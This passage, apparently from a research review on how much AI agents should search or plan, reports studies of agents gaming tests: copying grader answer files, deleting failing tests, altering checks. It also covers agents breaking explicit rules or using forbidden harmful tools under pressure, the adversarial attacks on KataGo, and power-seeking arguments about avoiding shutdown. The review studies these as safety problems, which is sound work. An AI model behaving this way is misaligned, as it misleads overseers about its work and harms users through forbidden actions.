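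Five steps is still too short for some dangers. Looking five steps ahead, SPICE had 73% fewer violations on average than a filter that used a neural network to predict long-term safety. But the neural network filter did better on three of the ten tasks. In adaptive cruise control, for example, it had 137 violations and SPICE had 286. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the neural network may have caught dangers further in the future, though the simplified model SPICE uses for its predictions may also explain the difference.

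In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) found a similar middle range for a simulated four-legged robot. A walking robot often falls because of something that happened several steps earlier, such as a foot scuffing the ground. Their system learns to predict whether the robot will fail within the next H time steps, and adjusts its movements slightly when failure looks likely. They trained it on flat ground and tested it on flat and uneven ground with stronger pushes.

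| Horizon in time steps | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Short-sighted, with more failures under strong disturbances |
| 25 (half a second) | The most consistent, with the best or nearly the best success rate in most conditions |
| 50 (one second) | Often over-cautious, with slower progress and sometimes more failures |

This system predicts the outcome directly instead of simulating one step after another, so accumulating errors can't explain the result at a horizon of 50. Ju and colleagues attribute it to training. Whether a robot will fall within a full second depends on much that can't be known yet, so the training examples are noisier and the predictions become too pessimistic on unfamiliar ground. The exact horizon they recommend deserves little weight, because the text gives 25 but their list of settings gives 5.

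Long horizons can also make a planner worse at its task, safety aside. *HaM-World* reports the return, which is the total reward the robot earned, when a trained planner looked further ahead with no other change.

| Task | Return with a horizon of 6 | Best horizon tested | Return with a horizon of 20 | Change from 6 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 12 | 61.7 | +4.8% |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 14 | 168.1 | −8.8% |
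| Reacher | 150.6 | 6 | 126.0 | −16.3% |
| Finger | 254.0 | 6 | 36.0 | −85.8% |

Planning 20 steps ahead took three to five times as long and lowered the return on three of the four tasks. The paper again attributes the lower returns to accumulated error, and predictions 20 steps ahead were 8 to 16 times as inaccurate as those three steps ahead. But predictions also got much worse on Cartpole, where the longer horizon helped.

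Two features of the test probably contributed. The planner tried the same number of candidate plans at every horizon, although a 20-step plan has many more possible variations than a six-step one. The model had also trained on sequences of only eight steps. A planner built for long horizons might do better, so the results are mainly a reason not to raise the horizon of an existing system without retesting it.

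No single number of steps is right for all of these systems. A useful horizon has to be long enough for a danger to develop within it and short enough that predictions stay reliable, but in some tasks predictions may become unreliable before the danger has developed.

A system can use different horizons for different purposes, so the cases for short and long horizons conflict less than they seem to. In SPICE, the filter looks five steps ahead while the agent learns from long-term reward. A cautious designer might want the reverse, with rewards that count only for a few steps and a safety check that looks much further ahead. That agent would have little reason to gather resources and would still notice the wall. None of these papers tests this combination, and someone would still have to list the dangers the check should look for.

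### Does more search protect against an opponent?

An opponent looks for the places where a program's model is wrong, whereas an accident happens at one by chance. Reading further ahead might help the program see through the opponent's tricks.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses tree search guided by a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Its search effort is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. More visits let it consider more moves and follow them further.

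The researchers trained an attacker by having it play against KataGo repeatedly. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
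|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost most games with 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The difference between the last two rows could be chance, since each covers only 50 games. KataGo was already stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, so its strength in normal play did not indicate how easily the attacker could beat it. Search presumably helped so little because it selects moves to examine using the same network that misjudges the rings.

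An earlier version of the attack suggests that search protects KataGo less when the attacker anticipates it. That attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. When KataGo searched with eight visits per move, the attacker won only 15%. But it had been planning as if KataGo did not search. When it simulated KataGo's search as well, it won 88%.

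Training on the weakness helped much more than search, at least at first. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the newer versions. It won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000. The ring weakness remained, although exploiting it now took more computing power. Search also seems to have helped more once the network evaluated these positions better, since the original network lost 82% of its games even with a million visits. This comparison is rough because the attackers were trained differently.

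Web agents face opponents too, because anyone who can put text or images on a page can try to steer an agent that reads it. In a tree search like that of Koh and colleagues, the language model that scores the pages can provide a second check on a step an attacker has suggested. But the model has to look at a page to score it, so an attacker who controls part of the page can try to influence the score too. If that works, more search gives the agent more chances to find the page the attacker wants it to choose.

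## Is stopping at "good enough" safer than picking the best?

A threshold ends a search as soon as some plan scores high enough, so harder problems take more search, whereas a limit on samples, rounds or lookahead ends it regardless of what it has found. Stopping at a threshold may be safer than picking the best plan, because an agent that doesn't need the highest score has less reason to choose a strange plan. This depends on how high the threshold is and on what happens when no ordinary plan reaches it.

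The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word satisficing in the 1950s. He argued that people rarely have the time or information to compare every option, so they settle for the first one that meets some standard. Someone selling a house, for instance, might set a minimum price and take the first offer that reaches it. In the late 1970s the economist Martin Weitzman worked out how high the standard should be when each further look takes time or money.

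### Weitzman's rule

Weitzman's problem is known as Pandora's box. A searcher faces closed boxes with prizes of unknown value, pays to open each one, and may stop at any time and keep the best prize found so far. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, describe the version that fits a language model, in which the supply of boxes is unlimited and all of them are alike. The best rule is then to keep opening boxes until a prize reaches the value $s$ that solves

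$$E[\max(X - s, 0)] = c$$

where $X$ is the value of the next prize and $c$ is the cost of opening a box. The left-hand side is the average amount by which one more box would improve on a prize worth $s$. If the best prize so far is worth less than $s$, another box is worth its cost, and otherwise it isn't. The threshold stays the same however long the search has lasted, because the unopened boxes are as promising as they were at the start.

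If the prizes are plans with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the left-hand side is $(1-s)^2/2$, so

$$s = 1 - \sqrt{2c}$$

With a computing penalty of 0.005 per plan, the threshold is 0.9 and the search takes about 10 draws. With a penalty of 0.00005, the threshold is 0.99 and the search takes about 100 draws. A lower computing penalty therefore raises the threshold for accepting a plan.

### What a threshold does about exploits

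The equation contains scores and costs but no true values. In the one-in-1,000 example, with the exploit that scores 2 and is worth −1, a search that takes the first plan to reach a threshold gives these results:

| Threshold | Average number of draws | Chance of accepting an exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1% | 0.93 |
| 0.94 | 16 | 1.6% | 0.94 |
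| 0.99 | 91 | 9% | 0.81 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 50% | About 0 |
| Above 1 | 1,000 | 100% | −1 |

These risks are close to those of best-of-n with the same number of draws, because both rules select an exploit if they draw one. The chance of accepting an exploit is exactly the average number of draws divided by 1,000 with a threshold, and slightly lower with best-of-n.

The threshold improves efficiency because it stops after a lucky early draw and continues after a run of poor ones. At its best, it achieves a true value of 0.94 with 16 draws on average, whereas best-of-n peaks at 0.91 with 22 draws.

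Weitzman's formula gives this best threshold of 0.94 when a draw costs about 0.002. If cheaper computing lowers that cost, the rule searches for too long and accepts worse plans. This assumes the designer left the exploits out of the calculation. A program that learned the real distribution of scores would count the exploit's score of 2 as a prize. Once a draw cost less than 0.001, it would set its threshold above 1 and keep searching until it found an exploit.

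If no ordinary plan can reach the threshold, a search without a cap continues until it finds an exploit. A cap of 100 draws would reduce the chance of ending on an exploit from 100% to 9.5%.

In the login job, the natural rule is to accept the first patch that passes all three tests. The risk then depends on how hard the bug is. Suppose 20% of the model's patches are real repairs and 1% are exploits that pass. The first passing patch will be an exploit about 5% of the time. If the bug is harder, so that only 0.1% are real repairs and exploits stay at 1%, that figure rises to 91%. In impossible coding tasks, where no real repair exists, every patch the rule accepts is an exploit.

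A cap of ten attempts reduces the 91% to about 10%, because most searches then end without a passing patch. With the easier bug, the same cap leaves about 9% of searches with nothing to submit. A threshold therefore needs both a cap and a target that ordinary plans can reach fairly often.

### Learning the threshold from the scores

Applying Weitzman's rule to a language model is complicated because the distribution of scores is unknown in advance, and a score that is excellent for one prompt may be mediocre for another.

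Kalayci and colleagues compare each answer's score with an estimate of the 99th percentile of scores for the same prompt. An answer at or above that level counts as fully acceptable, and lower scores count for less. To estimate the distribution of scores, the program draws a minimum number of answers and fits a curve to those that score above the median. It then calculates the threshold from the curve and stops if the best answer so far reaches it. Otherwise, it draws another answer and recalculates.

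They tested the method with four language models, two reward models and 200 prompts. It matched the quality of best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer samples, and saved the most at the strictest quality targets. When both methods used the same number of samples on average, the adaptive method found the higher-scoring answer more than 54% of the time in most cost settings.

The method was designed to save computing, and the experiments didn't test safety. They measured quality with the same reward model that controlled the stopping, so a higher-scoring exploit would have counted as a success. Scores above the benchmark earn nothing extra, which reduces the risk because sampling longer to find an extreme one brings no benefit. But the program returns the highest-scoring answer it has drawn, so it would still choose an exploit that outscored the rest. When the right threshold is uncertain, it uses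 a high estimate and keeps sampling, which is sensible if the only danger is missing a good answer.

### Choosing at random from the top

An agent can also avoid the extremes by making its final choice partly random. Jessica Taylor proposed such an agent, called a quantilizer, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. A quantilizer ranks the plans of a base policy by their score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ (the top 10% if $q = 0.1$), in proportion to how often the base policy produces each. The base policy might be a model of what a person would do, in which case the agent picks from the higher-scoring plans that a person might choose.

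The attraction is a guarantee that needs no knowledge of which plans are harmful. Restricting the choice to the top fraction $q$ can make any plan at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any kind of harm

$$E_q[\text{harm}] \le \frac{1}{q}\, E_1[\text{harm}]$$

where $E_1$ is the average under the base policy and $E_q$ the average under the quantilizer. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% does at most ten times the expected harm of the base policy, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same guarantee can achieve a higher expected score.

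Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, with n in place of $1/q$. In the one-in-1,000 example, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks the exploit about as often as best-of-100 does. But best-of-10,000 almost always picks an exploit, while a quantilizer that draws 10,000 plans and chooses at random among the top 100 still picks one only 10% of the time, because its search can get longer without its selection getting stricter.

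*When to use quantilization* works out what kind of error this protects against. It treats a plan's true value as its score plus a part the score leaves out, and assumes that this part does only limited harm on average under the base policy.

| What the score might leave out | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Harm of any size, but no benefits | Quantilizing, or copying the base policy if higher scores gain little |
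| Harm up to a fixed limit, and benefits of any size | Picking the top score, or copying the base policy |
| Harm and benefits of any size | Copying the base policy |

Quantilizing fails in the last case because the base policy's good record may come from rare plans with great hidden benefits, which a quantilizer might leave out. Even in the first case, it is worth using only if some plans are both fairly common and much better than average. Otherwise the permitted harm grows faster than the score.

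### Four objections to quantilizers

The guarantee caps expected harm at a multiple of the harm the base policy already does. If a model hard-codes the expected answers in 5% of its patches, and those patches all get the highest scores, a quantilizer with $q = 0.05$ may hard-code the answers every time. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trustworthy base policy would come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. They say performance seems to improve as a developer adjusts $q$, until the system fails, possibly without warning. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong, leaves open how a quantilizing agent could adjust its own threshold.

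The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many choices in a row. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an exploit takes five steps and the base policy takes each one 10% of the time, so it completes the exploit once in 100,000 attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with $q = 0.1$ might take all five every time, because each is within its top 10%. If the agent quantilized whole five-step plans instead, it would complete the exploit at most once in 10,000 attempts. But it would then have to generate and score complete plans before acting, which is hard if it needs to see the result of each step.

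A satisficing agent may also build a maximiser, because a program that maximises the score is a very effective way to reach a threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing decisions to a maximiser would be bizarre under its base policy. This argument is presumably weaker for coding agents, which write optimisation programs as part of their ordinary work. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents.

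The last objection is that choosing at random from the top options doesn't by itself make an agent modest. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends an argument about maximisers to other decision rules, including quantilizers whose base distribution makes every outcome equally likely. Suppose an agent can reach 99 outcomes if it stays switched on and only one if it lets people switch it off. For nearly any goal, most of the outcomes in its top 10% will require staying on, so picking among them at random leads to much the same behaviour as picking the best. A base policy that rarely resists being switched off would protect against this, and the random choice would help only by keeping the agent close to that policy.

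### Is there always a right amount of selection?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that even a very uninformative score can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

The first case is an agent that pursues its goal too hard. It understands its surroundings perfectly and maximises a fixed score that depends only on outcomes. For example, a utility company has a coding agent maintain a power grid's software and rewards it for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent taking random actions would cause little trouble, since it could hardly get a code change accepted.

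A company could forbid either trick after discovering it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such tricks to forbid in advance. They prove how much information about people's wishes a safe score must contain, and this amount grows as good outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about. They estimate informally that describing one outcome for the coding agent could take terabytes, and that a safe score might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

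That theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is. This is a very strong assumption, since a company that objects to a blackout in one town presumably objects to one in the next town. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would often be just as large.

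For Goldilocks' Law, they weaken the agent. It now chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies that maximises

$$\lambda \cdot E_P[\text{proxy score}] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

where $\lambda$ is the pressure to score well. $P_0$ is a random choice among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the particular surroundings or wishes involved. The law says that for any limit on how much information the score contains, however strict, there is some score within that limit and some positive $\lambda$ with which the agent does better on average than $P_0$. The proof assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes. It also assumes that the policies in $P_0$ sometimes differ in true value, because otherwise there would be nothing to select.

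When $\lambda$ is small, the gain in true value is roughly $\lambda$ times the covariance between the proxy score and the true value among the policies in $P_0$. Any score that is even slightly positively correlated with true value therefore helps at first.

The law doesn't provide a way to find the right pressure or estimate the gain, and it doesn't guarantee that a given developer's score has a useful setting. The reward models that lowered accuracy on Python problems from the second candidate on may not have had one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an agent this way also limits what it can achieve. They suggest using people's feedback and the agent's questions to update the score while the agent works.

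Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate beforehand the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit. They are writing about training, but the argument also applies to search. It seems too pessimistic for narrow tasks, because Gui and colleagues could estimate such points for best-of-n from checked answers. It is more convincing for an agent whose next task may be unlike any that people have checked, though developers would still need a way to decide where to set the limit.

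### Marking down doubtful scores

Another approach allows a long search but gives less credit to high scores that are likely to be wrong. Researchers call this pessimism. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from an upper limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison policy. Without constants and logarithms, the limit is

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon \sqrt{n}$$

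where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on the base policy's answers. $C$ is large if the comparison policy relies on answers that the base policy seldom writes. The first term is the loss from not having drawn a good enough answer yet, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the damage from scoring errors, and it grows.

Best-of-n has only one setting, n, to control both. Even with the ideal n, its loss can be as large as about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method would lose only about $\varepsilon$. For a typical error $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, again ignoring constants.

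Their own method makes an answer $y$ with score $r(y)$ more or less likely than under the base policy by the factor

$$\max\left(0, \frac{r(y) - b}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the degree of caution, and $b$ is a bar that the program calculates so that the probabilities add up to 1. The average of $\max(r - b, 0)$ must therefore equal $\beta$, which is Weitzman's equation with $\beta$ in place of the cost per draw. The program draws a batch of answers to estimate the bar. It then goes through the candidates one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its height above the bar, and stops at the first one it accepts. The method is a kind of satisficing with a random element.

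In the one-in-1,000 example, setting $\beta = 0.05$ puts the bar at 0.69. The method then picks the exploit 2.6% of the time, whether it has 1,000 candidates or a million, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. But its average true value is 0.85, and no other $\beta$ does noticeably better, while best-of-22 averages 0.91. The method therefore protects developers who don't know how many candidates to consider, but it does worse than picking the best of the right number when that number is known.

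The experiments also support this. Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-8,192 using four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model.

| Reward model | School maths, best-of-n | School maths, pessimistic | Competition maths, best-of-n | Competition maths, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
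| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The difference is clearly larger than the margins of error only for the smallest reward model on school maths, where best-of-n did worse than not searching. The pessimistic results also use the $\beta$ that worked best in each case. Huang and colleagues suspect that the gains are small because these tasks mark answers only as right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen n is already nearly optimal for such tasks.

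Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call that method too conservative, although Block is an author of both papers. Their objection is that it holds back all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They lower the score of each answer separately instead. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. When it predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike those it learned from, and the program subtracts a penalty proportional to the error:

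$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - \lambda \cdot \text{prediction error}$$

In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The network has to predict the representations of typical answers well but those of unusual answers poorly, because it detects unusual answers by its prediction errors. Larger versions predicted both more accurately, which made them worse at detecting unusual answers.

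They trained the network only on answers to school maths problems but also tested it on two harder sets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with OASST as the reward model.

| Problems | Score alone, best n | Score alone, n = 512 | Score with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Competition maths | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
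| Hard mixed reasoning | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

At n = 512, the penalty helped on all three sets. On the two harder ones, though, a developer who already knew the best n would have done better by stopping there without a penalty than by running a long search with the adjusted score. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most ordinary-looking answer worked best on those two sets. This is stronger evidence of how unreliable OASST was on those problems than of how to combine a score with a penalty.

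Picking ordinary answers works if the base policy usually approaches problems the right way. If a problem needs an unusual solution, the penalty on unusual answers would also count against the right one. A search that builds new plans from its best earlier ones could also find plans that get around the penalty. This seems to have happened when Tian and colleagues doubled the length of a search that used their round-trip check.

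## Do long tasks and tight limits push tool-using agents into shortcuts?

Stopping a search early usually gives it fewer chances to find an exploit. But limiting a tool-using agent can make exploits more likely, because the limit may cut off honest work that takes thirty steps and still allow a trick that takes three. The agent might also behave differently when its context shows that little time is left, or when a long task keeps going wrong.

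An agent can take a shortcut by exploiting a loophole in a test. It can also break a plain rule to finish the job, for example by booking a flight for someone who has forbidden flying.

### Chains of up to seven tasks

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on technical jobs such as cleaning data, searching server logs and speeding up a program. The agents had 15 minutes per task and did the tasks singly or in chains of up to seven, with each task building on the output of the last. A program outside the agent's reach checked whether the result was correct. Another searched the agent's logs for exploits, such as reading files meant for the grader, altering the checks or inventing the output of a skipped step. A run could therefore count as both correct and an exploit.

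Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used them in 13.9% of runs. DeepSeek-V3 used them in 0.6% of runs. It has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, but its later training relied mainly on worked examples instead of reinforcement learning.

Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. The rate rose sharply at five tasks, to an average of 8.1%, then levelled off or fell slightly in longer chains.

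Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step, where the grader applies a criterion the agent can't see, such as performance on data it never had. In the first four steps, the agent can check its own output, for instance by counting records. An agent that can't tell whether its honest work is good enough has more reason to produce something that merely looks right. If this is the cause, length matters only because longer chains are more likely to include such a step. A short task with a hidden criterion would then be riskier than a long one the agent can check throughout.

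The levelling-off supports this explanation. Even if the agent's behaviour never changed, longer chains would offer more opportunities for exploits, but the share of chains containing one should then rise steadily. With a constant 1.7% chance per task, that share would be about 3% for two-task chains, 8% for five-task chains and 11% for seven-task chains.

Other details fit less well. In the jobs that involve speeding up a program, the benchmark's task list has hidden tests at steps three and four. Thaman also built chains from much smaller tasks, such as checking dates or comparing version numbers, and reports a weaker version of the same trend, with a rate of 2.3% at length five. Those chains don't have the same fifth step, so something else about length may contribute.

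The sample is also too small to settle the question. Each model ran five chains of each length, so 8.1% is about five chains out of 65, and the true average could plausibly be between 3% and 17%. A better test would move the hidden criterion to step two and see whether the jump moves with it.

### Harder work with the same shortcuts available

Thaman made a hard version of every task, with two to ten times as much data, more decoy files and more hidden checks. Honest runs that succeeded took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones. All 13 models used exploits more often on the hard versions, and the average rate doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Each of the two Claude increases, taken alone, could be due to chance.

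Thaman concludes that exploits become attractive when they are much simpler than the honest solution. But the hard versions also had tighter time and memory budgets, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the extra work and how much from the limits.

The evaluation organisation METR found similar results to Thaman's on harder tasks in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by MIRI.

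Making the shortcuts harder to take worked well. Thaman did this by protecting the grading files, restricting which files the agent could read, randomising intermediate outputs and verifying each step.

| Environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Unprotected | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs only | 5.2% |
| Step verification only | 4.4% |
| Restricted file access only | 4.1% |
| Protected grading only | 3.8% |
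| All four | 0.8% |

The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Either the exploits had rarely produced correct results, or the agents could usually succeed without them.

The exact percentages may not be reliable. The unprotected rate of 6.5% is higher than the models' 4.6% average on standard tasks, and the paper doesn't explain why. It also reports rates of 0.3% to 0.8% for some models on particular kinds of job. But it describes fewer than 100 scored runs for each pairing of model and job type, so even one exploit would give a rate above 1%. Either there were more runs than the paper describes, or the rates were averaged in a way it doesn't explain. These problems probably don't change the conclusion, because the reduction is so large.

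Developers also have to update safeguards as agents look for ways around them. Rogero cites a technical report by the developers of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, who blocked certain commands for fetching code from the internet and found that the agents tried other commands to get the same result.

### How a short limit can favour shortcuts

One of Thaman's log-searching tasks takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. In one run, o3 instead used two calls to copy the answers from a file that belonged to the grader. With a cap of five calls, an agent could have finished the task only by taking a shortcut like this.

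An invented version of the login job shows how much this can matter. Suppose the agent repairs the code honestly in 95% of runs and deletes the failing tests in the other 5%. An honest repair takes 6 to 18 minutes, with every duration in that range equally likely, and deleting the tests takes 2 minutes.

| Time limit | Runs that pass honestly | Runs that pass by a shortcut | Share of passing runs that are shortcuts |
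|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 12 minutes | 47.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 8 minutes | 16% | 5% | 24% |
| 5 minutes | 0% | 5% | 100% |

The agent behaves the same way in every row. The time limit removes honest repairs without adding shortcuts. If the programmer restarts the job until some patch passes, the last column gives the chance of ending up with deleted tests. Training that rewards only passing runs would have a similar bias and teach the model to take the shortcut more often.

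Best-of-n avoids this problem when the limit applies only to the number of candidates, because every candidate gets finished. In that case, a small n is still the cautious choice if exploits are rare. But a limit on minutes, tokens or tool calls within each attempt favours quick approaches.

A tight limit makes an agent less likely to take a shortcut when the shortcut takes longer to find than the honest solution. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games, including a hidden file with the answer, so that a program could record every use. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often played several games before first using the file, then almost always used it again. A limit of one or two games would have prevented many of these exploits, and clearing the agent's memory between games might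 have prevented the repeats.

Roth and colleagues also come closest to testing a tighter limit directly. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, with five levels of difficulty and ten games per model at each level. They made two other puzzles harder by adding disks or shuffling the pieces more, which lengthens the honest solution. Across most of the five models and three games, exploits became more common as difficulty rose. But each Wordle guess also provides a clue, so allowing fewer guesses makes honest success less likely. A limit on an easy task might not have that effect, so the result may not apply there.

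### When a rule blocks the task

A limit can also make it impossible for an agent to complete its task without breaking a rule. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, study agents that run out of permitted options. They call the resulting tension "agentic pressure" and distinguish it from reward hacking, because the agent knows the rule and the scoring is not at fault.

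One study extended a trip-planning test from its usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50, without giving the agents corrective feedback. Across models, the agents satisfied fewer of the constraints on the trip. Their compliance fell more for the user's explicit requirements, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones, such as not visiting two cities at once. Unreliable tools had a similar effect. This is evidence that long runs become less reliable, but an agent that exceeds the budget at step 50 may have lost track of it rather than taken a shortcut.

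The main experiments used 1,000 cases involving travel, websites, software tools and medical advice. High pressure meant that a rule conflicted with the user's goal. In one case, the user urgently needed to reach Tokyo by 9:00, but the rules forbade flying and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The table gives the average share of applicable rules that the agent followed at each step, and the share of cases in which it succeeded. Reaching the goal counted as success even if the agent broke a rule. Refusing with a good explanation also counted as success when no permitted solution existed.

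| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

All five models followed fewer rules under pressure. Jiang and Tang interpret this as trading safety for success. That fits GPT-4o well but Gemini 2.5 Pro poorly, because Gemini's rule-following fell the most and it also succeeded less often.

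The high-pressure cases combine deadlines, failing tools, forbidden options and urgent language, and the results don't separate their effects, so we can't tell from them what a time limit does by itself.

### Deadlines compared with other kinds of pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives results by type of pressure. It tested 12 models in 979 simulated work scenarios, each with a safe tool and a harmful one that would finish the same task. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent learned that it hadn't caused the error.

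The agent then received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, with up to 12 turns to respond to each. In the time condition, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, the stated consequences of delay grew worse, and the interval between progress checks fell from a month to a second. The resource condition reduced resources such as processing power and communication. One description of this condition also includes a shrinking time allocation, but the paper's main list has memory instead.

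Misuse here means the agent used the harmful tool at any point in the run. The table gives the average for all 12 models and the results for three of them.

| Type of pressure | Average | o3 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 2.2% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Time | 46.4% | 12.6% | 44.4% | 15.9% |
| Scarce resources | 48.2% | 11.9% | 49.4% | 17.3% |
| Financial losses | 49.0% | 10.4% | 52.6% | 10.8% |
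| Less oversight | 48.2% | 8.5% | 55.2% | 11.8% |
| Threats to the agent | 45.3% | 10.5% | 35.7% | 9.7% |
| Offers of power | 42.8% | 10.4% | 40.9% | 7.2% |

Time pressure raised misuse about as much as the other five types of pressure did. It had the largest effect of the six on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on average three other types raised misuse more. The six averages are within about six percentage points of each other. By comparison, giving the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name while keeping the same warnings raised average misuse by 17 points.

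Even these figures don't isolate the effect of the deadline, because every pressure message, including those about lost revenue, mentioned how much time the agent had left. The deadline also moved closer at the same rate in all six conditions.

The timing of the misuse suggests that close deadlines contributed little. On average across models, 35% of the misuse happened before any pressure message. Another 23% came at the first message, when the deadline was still more than six months away. Under 4% came at the last two messages, when less than an hour was left, even though more than half of an average model's runs had reached that stage without misuse.

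The rise from 18.6% to more than 40% may be due as much to longer runs as to pressure. A run without pressure messages lasted at most 12 turns, while one with all of them could last 156, and the safe tool failed throughout. If the agent gave up, the run continued with the next message. An agent with a 5% chance of using the harmful tool in each round would use it at least once in nearly half of all 13-round runs, even if the messages had no effect. To separate the two causes, researchers would need runs of equal length with neutral messages.

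### Do threats and urgent language matter?

The evidence on verbal pressure alone is mixed. In their puzzle games, Roth and colleagues threatened some agents with replacement or punishment for losing. These threats made little difference to how often the models used exploits, and the Claude and Gemini models used them less under greater stress. The same agents had responded clearly to harder puzzles.

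Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested newer models in two ways. They first asked seven models to choose between an honest option and a shortcut in written workplace dilemmas. The pressure rose from none to a time limit, an impossible task, repeated failure and finally a threat of shutdown. Each step up raised the odds of choosing the shortcut by 40%, but this figure is an average over the whole scale and doesn't isolate the effect of time limits. Models made almost all of the shortcut choices when the researchers asked them to assume human impulses. When answering as themselves, they chose the shortcut in only 1 of 700 dilemmas.

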